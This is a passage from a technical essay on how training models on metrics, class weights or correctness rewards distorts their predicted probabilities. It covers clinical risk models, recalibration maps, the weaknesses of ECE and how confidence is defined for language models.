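| BLEU reward minus its running average | 95% | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, comparing five samples | 104% | 27.08 |
| Cross-entropy on reference translations | 25% | 29.38 |

Training with a constant reward made the model peakiest and did not improve BLEU, while cross-entropy training on reference translations improved BLEU the most with the smallest rise in peakiness. The BLEU score for the constant reward matches the starting model's to two decimals in every run, so it probably belongs to the starting checkpoint. The constant reward still didn't help, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that scores deteriorated during this training.

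Their other experiment is less convincing. On familiar text, the variants that became peakier mostly scored higher too, and the exception they point to is a difference of 0.06 BLEU, which is within the variation between runs. So peakiness may explain part of a small gain on familiar text, but it can't explain gains of two to seven points on new text. According to both papers, training on the metric makes the distributions peakier, but neither measured how this affected cross-entropy.

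*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models that solve maths problems. The models had learned from a mixture of datasets with different solution formats. After reinforcement learning with either GRPO or the older PPO algorithm, they tended to settle on one format. In one GRPO run, the model switched from ordinary language to the format of the TinyGSM dataset, and its performance dropped during the switch. If formats are treated as classes, this is both concentration and class skew, because the same format came to dominate across problems.

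### Class weights and balanced metrics

The shift of predicted probability toward one class is often deliberate. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sick patients and on healthy ones, is only 50%. To improve balanced accuracy, developers commonly multiply the loss on the rare class by a weight *w*. In this example, a weight of 9 makes the two classes count equally.

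For a patient whose true risk is *q*, the expected weighted loss of reporting *p* is

−*w* *q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *w* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

The weight therefore multiplies every patient's odds. A true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 1.

| True risk | Best report with a weight of 9 | Cross-entropy of the true risk | Cross-entropy of the weighted report |
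|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.098 | 0.203 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.693 | 1.204 |

The weight adds ln 9, or about 2.20, to every patient's logit. The ranking doesn't change, so AUC doesn't either, and subtracting 2.20 from each logit recovers the true risks.

Balanced accuracy improves because the weight moves patients across the usual cut-off of 0.5. If a patient has probability *q* of being sick, labelling them sick contributes *q*/0.1 to expected balanced accuracy, and labelling them healthy contributes (1 − *q*)/0.9, up to a common factor. These contributions are equal at *q* = 0.1, so the best rule is to label everyone above 10% as sick. The weighted model gives a patient at exactly 10% a probability of 0.5, so its default cut-off applies this rule. An unweighted model with a cut-off of 0.1 would assign the same labels without changing its probabilities.

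With more than two classes, the best reported probability for each class is proportional to the class's weight times its true probability. If foxes are rare and get 3.6 times the weight of cats and dogs, the reported probabilities for the original blurry photograph change from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.48, 0.24, 0.29), and the expected cross-entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.00.

Class weights are also a common way to raise macro-F1. A class with a handful of examples counts as much as the largest one in this metric, so moving probability toward rare classes tends to help. No fixed weight is exactly right, because the best cut-off for F1 differs between classes.

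*When Better Means Worse*, a post from a 2026 course at Central European University, gives an example with 58,000 consumer complaints in 113 categories. The rarest category got 3.6 times the weight of the most common. With this weighting, macro-F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.216 and the number of categories with an F1 of zero fell from 49 to 39, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. According to the post, the weighted model is worse for a company that mostly routes complaints in a few large categories, but better for one whose regulator checks that it can recognise all 113.

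Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Undersampling randomly discards examples of the common class, and oversampling duplicates examples of the rare class, until the classes are the same size. For a model trained on cross-entropy, including nine copies of each positive has the same optimum as giving each positive a weight of 9. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. This changes the distribution of positives as well as their number, so subtracting a constant from the log-odds may not fully correct the predicted probabilities.

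Developers don't always recognise weighting and resampling as equivalent. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a hospital warning system for an event that occurs in 4.4% of time windows. The paper rejects oversampling because it would distort the base rate, yet it weights positives about 22-fold, which turns a true probability of 4.4% into a prediction of about 50%. Calibrating afterwards on data with the real event rate could correct either distortion.

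### Clinical risk models trained on balanced data

Medical researchers have tested these corrections most thoroughly, because doctors use the predicted risk itself. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compares logistic regressions fitted to the original training data with ones fitted to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. The models predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women, about 20% of whom had a malignancy.

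AUC on the test set was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every model. With a cut-off of 0.5, the standard model trained on the original data correctly classified only 31% of the malignant tumours but 96% of the benign ones. The balanced models correctly classified roughly 70% to 75% of the malignant tumours and roughly 75% to 78% of the benign ones. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had about the same effect as balancing.

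The balanced models greatly overestimated risk. The calibration intercept measures this error as the constant that must be added to every logit to make the average predicted risk match the observed event rate, so a negative intercept means that predicted risks are too high. If balancing only multiplies the odds, the intercept should be minus the log of the ratio of common to rare cases.

The table compares that prediction with the ovarian results, simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, and one of the ten real datasets analysed in *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026).

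| Data | Share of positives | Intercept without balancing | Predicted intercept after balancing | Measured intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19.2% | 0.05 to 0.06 | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 10% | about 0 | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | about 0 | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −0.20 | −3.18 | −3.27 oversampled, −3.42 undersampled, −1.81 SMOTE |

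The simple formula predicts the miscalibration well, except for SMOTE on the diabetes data. In the simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted only the intercept on the original training data, which brought nearly all the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and on data from a stroke trial, the corrected predictions were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

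Andersen and colleagues evaluated models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks on datasets covering 605,842 patients and outcomes from diabetes to death in intensive care. Depending on the method, balancing the classes lowered the median AUC by 0.002 to 0.010 and raised the median Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, random oversampling left XGBoost's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162.

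In their sepsis results, balancing made predicted survival too low, with intercepts of about +2.5. Because 92.6% of patients survived, balancing moved probability toward death. A model of cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even before any resampling. Its Brier score was 0.201, although predicting the average risk of about 3% for every patient would have scored about 0.03. Its developers had probably weighted the classes already, in which case comparing the model before and after resampling understates how much balancing worsens its calibration.

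Logistic regression is the easiest case, because its intercept can absorb the change in class shares. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024; published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025) tested six algorithms with four class imbalance corrections and with none, using 2,000 simulated datasets in each of 18 settings. The table gives medians for four of the algorithms when 2% of patients had the event. A calibration slope below 1 means the logits are too far apart, so the predictions are too extreme.

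| Algorithm | AUC, original data | AUC, undersampled | AUC, oversampled | Slope, original data | Slope, undersampled | Slope, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

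Balancing sometimes improves ranking. Undersampling raised the support vector machine's AUC from 0.71 to 0.84, though this only matched logistic regression on the original data. The simulated predictors were normally distributed, which suits logistic regression, so the support vector machine might have the advantage on other data. In Andersen and colleagues' study, the one clear gain in AUC also came from undersampling. Undersampling 3.7 million blood glucose records raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

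Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often failed to restore calibration, but they adjusted only the intercept. This corrects the average predicted risk but leaves a calibration slope of 0.25 unchanged. Fitting a slope as well would have corrected more of the miscalibration.

Random forests with oversampling were often well calibrated in the simulations, but Carriero and colleagues did not explain why. A tree flexible enough to isolate a single patient may put that patient's duplicates in the same leaf, where they hardly affect anyone else's prediction. In their test on intensive care records, however, every corrected model, including these forests, overestimated the risk of death.

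*Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* reports calibration intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91 and attributes them to aggressive imbalance correction. The test set contained only 13 deaths, so the exact values are uncertain. Weaker correction and recalibration both improved calibration.

### Language models trained as classifiers

Reinforcement learning can produce the opposite skew, toward the common class. With a binary correctness reward, a language model's best policy is to always give the more likely label. On imbalanced data, putting all the probability on that label produces class skew. For example, if 22% of patients return to hospital but no individual's risk is above 50%, the best policy is to predict that nobody will return, which gives readmission a class skew of −0.22.

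Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar shift in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict readmission from discharge summaries, first on written explanations and then with a variant of GRPO. The GRPO stage raised macro-F1 from 0.620 to 0.652 when each batch contained equal numbers of both classes. Without that balancing, macro-F1 fell to 0.586, and the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, although 22% were readmitted.

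These figures are shares of predicted labels, not average probabilities, and a calibrated model that always chose the likelier label could also have predicted few readmissions. The collapse may therefore maximise the reward rather than reflect a failure of the algorithm. GRPO's normalisation of rewards can add a further skew.

The same variant without balancing did no harm on legal contracts, where macro-F1 was 0.857 without balancing and 0.851 with it, even though the smallest of the three classes had only an 11% share. The model could tell the contract classes apart much better than it could predict readmission, so the rare class was often the most likely one. Imbalance seems to cause collapse mainly when the inputs leave a lot of uncertainty about the class.

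Balancing the batches harms calibration in a way that Zhou and colleagues' metrics can't detect. It raises the relative weight of readmitted patients about 3.5 times, so the best policy predicts readmission for anyone with a risk above 22%. This new cut-off suits balanced accuracy, but the predicted probabilities still move toward 0 for patients below it and toward 1 for patients above it.

Training on balanced data can still favour one label if that label is easier to get right. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws, using versions of programs from before and after a fix. One of its rewards requires the model to name the type of flaw. Suppose a program has a 60% chance of being flawed and the model would name the right type 40% of the time. Reporting a flaw is rewarded with probability 0.24. If "safe" gets the same reward on a sound program, it is rewarded with probability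 0.40, so answering "safe" has the higher expected reward even though the program is probably flawed.

*VULPO* (2025) reports a similar drift on the same task, toward the easier "not vulnerable" answer, and counters it with a larger reward for correctly finding flaws. Making that reward too large also hurt performance, possibly because the model settled on a few patterns that earned high rewards. The paper infers the drift indirectly, from how rarely the model solved problems within eight attempts.

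Training a model toward a verdict on one input can also make that verdict more likely on others, because all inputs share the network's weights. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyses GRPO on a model that judges whether programs contain bugs. In every model it measured, the gradients for buggy and correct programs pointed in similar directions on average. An update that makes "correct" more likely for a sound program therefore tends to make it more likely for buggy programs too. Whether this shift continues depends on the reward for each answer on each kind of program and on how strongly updates on one kind affect the other.

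### When errors have unequal costs

Deliberately skewing a model's output is defensible when the model has a single use and the relative harm of its errors is known and stable. For example, if missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should act on any risk above 10%. Training with a weight of 9 on disease cases moves that threshold to 0.5, so software that only accepts a cut-off of 0.5 makes the right decisions.

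Class balancing, however, weights errors by the class shares, so the weights are right only if they happen to match the costs of those errors. When 1% of cases are positive, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, and when 30% are positive, it counts only 2.3 times as much, whatever the disease.

The shift also causes errors if someone downstream treats the output as a probability and applies the losses again. The screening clinic from earlier, where a miss has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, calls back anyone whose predicted risk is above 1/11. With a class-balanced model for a disease with 10% prevalence, that cut-off corresponds to a true risk of 1.1%. The clinic would call back a patient whose true risk is 2%, for an expected loss of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for not calling them back.

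Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same problem in their ovarian models. They measured net benefit, which counts correct referrals and subtracts false alarms, weighted by the relative harm that the cut-off implies. At cut-offs of 0.3 and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better than using them.

The relative seriousness of each kind of error also differs between hospitals and between patients, and a developer can adjust a cut-off to match without retraining the model. A developer who prefers to train with weights can record the weight, use the weighted logits for labels and subtract ln *w* from them before reporting a probability. The subtraction no longer works once training on correctness has driven the outputs close to 0 or 1, because patients with true risks of 5% and 40% then get almost the same prediction.

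## Measuring and repairing the loss of calibration

A developer can estimate calibration loss by recalibrating the model and seeing how far cross-entropy falls:

1. Run the trained model on held-out data and fit a recalibration map, a function that turns the predicted probabilities into corrected ones, by minimising cross-entropy.
2. Compute the model's cross-entropy on separate test data, before and after applying the map.
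3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

For model B, which was right on 75% of items but always 99% confident, this gives 1.159 − 0.562 = 0.597 nats. Ferrer and Ramos, who propose this measure, also divide it by the raw cross-entropy. On that scale, 52% of model B's cross-entropy comes from miscalibration.

The map must be tested on data separate from the data used to fit it. A network almost never gives exactly the same output twice, so a flexible enough map could turn each output in the fitting data into certainty about that item's label. Scored on the same data, the map would have a cross-entropy of zero, and all of the original loss would look like miscalibration. The model's own training data is also unsuitable for fitting the map, because even an overfitted network is usually well calibrated on it. When labelled data are scarce, the developer can split the test data into five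 parts, for example, and score each part with a map fitted on the other four.

Cross-entropy is hard to compare between tasks, so Ferrer and Ramos divide it by the cross-entropy of a constant forecast that gives each class its share of the data. A ratio above 1 means the model's probabilities are worse than that constant forecast. The table gives some of their results, obtained with a calibration map that has a single temperature and an offset for each class.

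| Task and model | Normalised cross-entropy, raw | After recalibration | Share due to miscalibration | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing voices | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 0.018 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, GPT-2 | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4% | 0.344 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 0.392 | 0.247 | 36.9% | 0.197 |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% | 0.056 |

The first system judges whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Its raw probabilities had about twice the loss of the constant forecast, but recalibration removed almost all of that loss. With two classes, this recalibration cannot change the order of the scores, so the system must already have separated same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs almost perfectly.

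### How the choice of map affects the result

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that perfect recalibration requires knowing how often each class occurs among the cases given the same output, which is hard to estimate. The developer therefore has to choose a limited family of recalibration maps, and the measured calibration loss depends on that choice.

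The table gives the lowest cross-entropy that each family of maps can reach for the two models from the discussion of class skew. The concentrated model assigns a probability of 0.98 to each blurry photograph's most likely class, and the skewed model swaps dog and fox on one of the three kinds.

| Map | Concentrated model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.854 | 0.971 |
| One temperature | 0.950 | 0.963 |
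| One temperature and one offset per class | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Observed frequencies for each output | 0.898 | 0.898 |

A single temperature removes about 95% of the concentrated model's calibration loss, but only about a tenth of the skewed model's. Adding offsets brings the skewed model's average probability for each class into line with that class's share, but 70% of its calibration loss remains because the offsets improve predictions for the one faulty kind of photograph and worsen them for the other two. The method in the last row finds the whole loss, which is possible here only because each model has three different outputs.

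Berta and colleagues note that a larger family of recalibration maps can detect more complicated miscalibration but is more likely to overfit the data used to fit it. Ferrer and Ramos saw both underfitting and overfitting in simulations. When a ten-class model assumed the wrong class shares, temperature scaling failed to show how severe the miscalibration was. In a two-class test with 400 items, histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin, made a perfectly calibrated model worse on fresh data. The measured calibration loss was therefore negative.

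If recalibration lowers cross-entropy on fresh data, then, apart from sampling error, at least that much of the original loss was due to miscalibration. A small drop is weaker evidence that there was little miscalibration, because a better recalibration map might have lowered the loss further.

### Why ECE can miss the damage

ECE depends on where its bin edges lie. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.78, and the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.62. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.8, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 raises ECE to 0.16.

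Narrow bins instead tend to make ECE too high, because each bin contains fewer predictions. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.7, its accuracy on them will differ from 0.7 by about 0.037 on average, just by chance. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these differences don't cancel out. Ferrer and Ramos point out that computing ECE amounts to fitting a histogram-binning map on the test data and scoring it on the same data. Using bins with equal numbers of predictions reduces the resulting bias but doesn't remove it.

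ECE is also a poor guide to how much miscalibration adds to the loss. If a model always predicts a 5% risk of an event that happens 0.1% of the time, its ECE is only 0.049. Its cross-entropy is 0.054 nats, compared with 0.008 for always predicting 0.1%, so calibration loss makes up 85% of the total. The voice system's ECE may be low for a similar reason, if few of its pairs came from the same speaker. Conversely, RepVGG had an ECE of 0.056 on CIFAR-100, but recalibration lowered its cross-entropy by less than 1%.

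Because ECE usually covers only the top class, it is zero for the skewed model above, whose calibration loss is 0.073 nats. It is also zero for a forecaster who always reports the class shares. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) show that the same weakness affects a version of ECE for language-model agents, which estimate their chance of success at each step of a task. A forecast that is right on average in every bin scores zero, even if it doesn't distinguish successes from failures within a bin. Their experiments also show a different weakness in ranking metrics, which could stay almost the same when recalibrating the forecasts changed proper scores substantially.

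A better-calibrated model can still have a higher loss. On CIFAR-10, a recalibrated ResNet-20 had a normalised cross-entropy of 0.101. RepVGG without recalibration had a lower one, 0.092, even though a fifth of its loss came from miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos rightly conclude that developers should compare models by a proper score and use calibration measures only to decide whether to add a recalibration step. Calibration loss is still useful for judging what training on a metric did to the probabilities, because it shows how much of the damage a developer can repair without retraining.

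### When training on a proper loss gives calibration

Real networks rarely reach the optimum of a strictly proper loss, but they can be close to calibrated without reaching it. For predictions with two outcomes, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower a proper loss by much.

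Let *f* be the predicted probability and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. A smooth adjustment adds an amount η(*f*) to each prediction, where the slope of η is never steeper than 1, so similar predictions get similar corrections. The theorem for squared error relates two quantities:

- The post-processing gap, *G*, is the largest reduction in average squared error that a smooth adjustment can achieve.
- The smooth calibration error, *s*, is the largest possible average of (*y* − *f*) η(*f*), where η has the same limit on its slope and stays between −1 and 1. It is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated.

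The theorem is

*s*² ≤ *G* ≤ 2*s*

The upper bound holds because adjusting a prediction by η reduces its squared error by 2(*y* − *f*)η − η². The first term averages at most 2*s* and the second can only lower the total, so *G* is at most 2*s*. The lower bound comes from adjusting each prediction by *s* times the η that attains *s*. The average reduction is then 2*s*² minus *s*² times the average of η². Since η² is never more than 1, the reduction is at least *s*². If an adjusted prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearer end reduces the error further.

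Model B has a smooth calibration error of about 0.12. The theorem therefore guarantees that the best smooth adjustment lowers its squared error by between 0.014 and 0.24. That adjustment moves predictions of 0.99 to 0.75 and predictions of 0.01 to 0.25, which lowers squared error by 0.058.

The same inequality fails for cross-entropy. For example, if two equally common groups have true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, a model could predict ε for the first and 1 − ε for the second. As ε approaches zero, the smooth calibration error approaches only 0.05, but the amount by which recalibration could reduce cross-entropy grows without limit.

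Błasiok and colleagues therefore use a version for cross-entropy that adjusts the logits instead of the probabilities. The adjustment can move a logit by at most 4, and its slope is still at most 1. With *G*′ for the largest reduction in cross-entropy and *s*′ for a matching calibration error defined on logits, the result is

2*s*′² ≤ *G*′ ≤ 4*s*′

The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than *s*′. So if no adjustment of this kind lowers cross-entropy by more than 0.02 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1.

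With logit changes limited to 4, much of the loss from near-zero probabilities goes unmeasured. If ε is one in a billion, the calibration loss in the example is 1.75 nats, but moving each logit by 4 recovers only 0.40. The theorem is better suited to explaining when models are calibrated than to measuring the loss from miscalibration.

Błasiok and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why ordinary cross-entropy training often gives good calibration. A deep network can represent a smooth adjustment of its own output by adding a few layers. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should find it. When no such adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, the network is close to calibrated. They present this explanation as an intuition and don't prove that standard training behaves this way.

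The relevant loss is the loss on new data. Older image networks memorised their small training sets, so their test loss could still be easy to reduce. Models trained on massive datasets have a training loss much closer to their test loss, which may explain why many of them are better calibrated.

When a model is too simple, minimising cross-entropy can produce miscalibrated forecasts, as logistic regression shows. Suppose a single feature *x* is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the negative class and from −1 to 3 in the positive class, and the classes are equally common. The true probability of a positive is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1, but logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve, and the best one predicts about 0.81 just below *x* = 1. Its cross-entropy is about 0.42 nats, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 0.5. Minimising cross-entropy therefore favours this miscalibrated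 but more informative forecast over the constant one, which is perfectly calibrated. A smooth adjustment to the predictions would reduce the loss further, but logistic regression cannot represent it.

Training on a metric such as accuracy or the linear score removes the pressure that this explanation relies on. The theorem still implies that if such a model has a large smooth calibration error, there is a smooth map that lowers its squared error or cross-entropy. It doesn't establish how much data a developer needs to find that map, or how the result extends to more than two classes.

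### Small calibration errors that hide large gains

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) give the smooth calibration error a simpler interpretation in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*. It is, to within a factor of two, the average distance predictions and outcomes would have to move to become perfectly calibrated.

They also show that post-processing can greatly improve a model whose smooth calibration error is already small. Suppose the two outcomes are equally common, and a model predicts 0.51 whenever the outcome is 0 and 0.49 whenever it is 1. Moving every prediction by 0.01, to 0.5, would make the model calibrated, so its smooth calibration error is only about 0.005. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model is wrong every time. A map that sends 0.51 to 0 and 0.49 to 1 makes it right every time and cuts its cross-entropy from 0.713 nats to zero. No smooth map can do this,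 because it would have to move two almost equal predictions far apart.

Adding random noise to the predictions closes this loophole. If the noise is uniform between −σ and σ, no map of the noisy predictions can improve a bounded proper loss by more than a constant times σ + *s*/σ. Setting σ = √*s* makes this bound proportional to √*s*. The noise works by making 0.49 and 0.51 hard to tell apart, so it also destroys the useful information in that difference. The bound applies to the Brier score but not to cross-entropy, which is unbounded.

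Gopalan and colleagues also studied how far a map would have to move a model's predictions to calibrate them perfectly. They proved that estimating this distance precisely requires a number of samples that grows at least with the square root of the number of distinct predictions. Since a network's predictions are nearly all distinct, this is another reason to accept a limited family of maps.

### Matching the repair to the distortion

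Temperature scaling suits a model that is overconfident or underconfident to the same degree everywhere. Model B's two logits differ by ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, but since its accuracy is 75%, they should differ by ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Dividing the logits by a temperature of about 4.2 corrects this. Berta and colleagues proved that a single temperature removes all the calibration loss of a linear model when two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), temperature scaling also left the tested models close to calibrated, in both top-class confidence and individual class probabilities.

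Berta and colleagues found that some existing software was slow to fit the temperature or chose a poor value, even though it is only one number. Cross-entropy is a convex function of one divided by the temperature, so repeatedly halving a search interval finds the best value. On their benchmark, no alternative gave a lower test loss than this method.

A temperature cannot remove class skew. In the disease example, a weight of 9 moved a patient with a 10% risk to a log-odds of zero, and dividing zero by any temperature still gives zero. The repair is an offset of −ln 9. A developer who doesn't know the weight can fit one offset per class along with the temperature:

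*p*′ = softmax(*z*/*T* + *b*)

Here *z* is the list of logits, *T* the temperature and *b* the list of offsets. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a class's offset is the average corrected probability of that class minus its actual share of the examples. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so the fitted map has no class skew on the data used to fit it.

Unlike a temperature, offsets can change the top class. Before recalibration, GPT-2 made almost as many errors on the film reviews as a forecaster who always gave the more common answer. Recalibrating with offsets and a temperature cut its errors to less than a quarter of that number. Offsets could also undo a shift that a developer made on purpose to improve a metric such as balanced accuracy. That developer should keep the original outputs for assigning labels.

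Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. This helps if a model is far too confident about cats but only slightly too confident about dogs. For 100 classes, it requires fitting 200 numbers, compared with 101 for a single temperature with offsets. Matrix scaling also lets each class's corrected logit depend on the logits of all the other classes, which requires fitting 10,100 numbers and using much more held-out data.

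For two classes, isotonic regression allows any map that never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can correct distortions that no single temperature and offset can fit. The F1 surrogate that Lee and colleagues proposed produces one such distortion, turning true probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 into about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.75.

The usual algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, sorts the items by predicted probability and merges neighbouring groups whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. If five items in ascending order have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the algorithm merges the second and third into a group with a frequency of 0.5, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Ferrer and Ramos note that the result is the best order-preserving map on the fitting data for every proper loss, but that it overfits easily. In this example the map assigns probabilities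 of exactly 0 and 1, so one contrary outcome among new items would make the cross-entropy infinite. Mixing in a small uniform probability prevents this.

| Distortion | Simplest suitable map |
|---|---|
| The same degree of overconfidence or underconfidence everywhere | One temperature |
| A known class weight or resampling ratio | A fixed offset, with nothing to fit |
| An unknown shift toward some classes | One temperature and one offset per class |
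| Different degrees of overconfidence in different classes | Vector scaling |
| A curved but order-preserving distortion, with two classes | Isotonic regression |

### What recalibration cannot restore

A recalibration map cannot separate inputs that receive the same output from the model, and training on a metric can give many inputs the same output. The F1 surrogate predicts 1 for every item with a true probability of at least one third. If half of those items have a true probability of 0.4 and half have 0.9, the best map assigns 0.65 to all of them. The average cross-entropy is then 0.647 nats, compared with 0.499 for predicting the true probabilities.

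Rounding can create such ties even when the network's logits differ between inputs. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class model's top probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logits differ by more than about 17. Two items with logit differences of 20 and 40 therefore have the same top probability. A developer who plans to recalibrate should save the logits, which preserve the difference between such items.

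Recalibration also usually fails to correct wrong rankings. Suppose a model predicts 60% for patients with a true risk of 10%, and 40% for an equal number of patients with a true risk of 30%. A temperature and an offset can't reverse the order. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and predicts 20% for both, which is calibrated but hides the difference in risk. A more flexible map could correct the order if the error were consistent and there were plenty of held-out data. But patients of both kinds are usually scattered across the range of predictions, so no map can separate them using the output alone.

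A map may also fail on data unlike the data used to fit it. Ferrer and Ramos warn that calibration seems more sensitive to such differences than the ability to separate classes is. In the shadow study, for example, temperatures fitted on two cities did not help on average in a third.

If only the class shares have changed, a developer can correct the predicted probabilities without new labels. Suppose one hospital fits a calibration map where 10% of patients have a disease, and another uses it where 30% do. The second hospital can get the right risks by adding the log of the ratio between the new odds and the old, ln((0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9)) = 1.35, to every patient's log-odds. This assumes that patients with the disease have the same mix of features in both hospitals, as do patients without it. The developer can also estimate cross-entropy for the second hospital from the first one's test data,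 by weighting each patient's loss by the new share of their class divided by the old share. Other changes require labelled examples from the new setting.

### What to report beside the metric

Developers can compute the following measures on the same test set they use for the metric. Also reporting them for a control run trained on cross-entropy shows how much of the calibration loss comes from training on the metric.

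- Raw and recalibrated cross-entropy, with the type of map and the data used to fit it. Dividing both by the cross-entropy of a constant forecast of the class shares makes them easier to compare across tasks.
- The median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile of the loss on individual items.
- The share of items whose correct class has a predicted probability below 0.001. In a calibrated model, this share should match the total probability that the model gives to all classes below 0.001, averaged over items. A clearly higher share is a sign of overconfidence.
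- The class skew of each class, computed from the predicted probabilities and not from the predicted labels.

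## Language models rewarded for correct answers

An image classifier outputs its predictive distribution directly. A language model solving a maths problem instead writes its reasoning one token at a time and ends with an answer, and many different texts can end with the same answer. The model's probability for an answer is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end with it.

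### The expected reward as a linear score

Let *m*(*z*) be the probability that the model writes the text *z*. The probability of the answer *y* is then

*p*(*y*) = Σ *m*(*z*), over all texts *z* that end with *y*

For example, suppose a model reaches the answer 12 by algebra with probability 0.35 and by counting with probability 0.25, gets 15 through a sign error with probability 0.30, and gets 18 by misreading the question with probability 0.10. Its predictive distribution is 0.6 for 12, 0.3 for 15 and 0.1 for 18.

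When a language model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the total probability of the texts that end with the correct answer. This is the linear score, *p*(correct answer). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that maximum-likelihood training would use the logarithm of this probability instead.

The logarithm matters when a model trains on many problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average reward of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats. A model that solves one of them 98% of the time and the other 2% of the time has the same average reward but a cross-entropy of 1.966 nats. REINFORCE adds up the gradients from the successful samples and divides by the number of all samples. Changing only the divisor, to the number of successful samples, gives a gradient that approaches the log score's as the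 number of samples grows.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that a model trained with a reward of 1 or 0 is likely to be overconfident, because the linear score is highest when all the probability is on the most likely answer. Testing this prediction requires a definition of a language model's confidence, and researchers use several.

### Three kinds of confidence

Studies of language models use the word "confidence" for three different quantities:

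- Token probability is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, average its logarithm over all the tokens in a response.
- Answer frequency is how often the same answer comes up when the model attempts a problem repeatedly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the share of the most common answer among 50 samples. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, convert the entropy of the sampled answers into a score, exp(−entropy).
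- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes after its answer. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measure this, while Ma and colleagues measure both stated confidence and token probability.

For a single response, the probabilities of the tokens, the probability of the whole text, the frequency of the answer across repeated attempts, and the model's stated confidence can differ widely. A 500-token solution might have an average probability of 0.98 per token, which gives the whole text a probability of about 0.00004. If the model attempts the problem 100 times, it might give the same answer 60 times. If someone asks how sure it is, it might write 95%.

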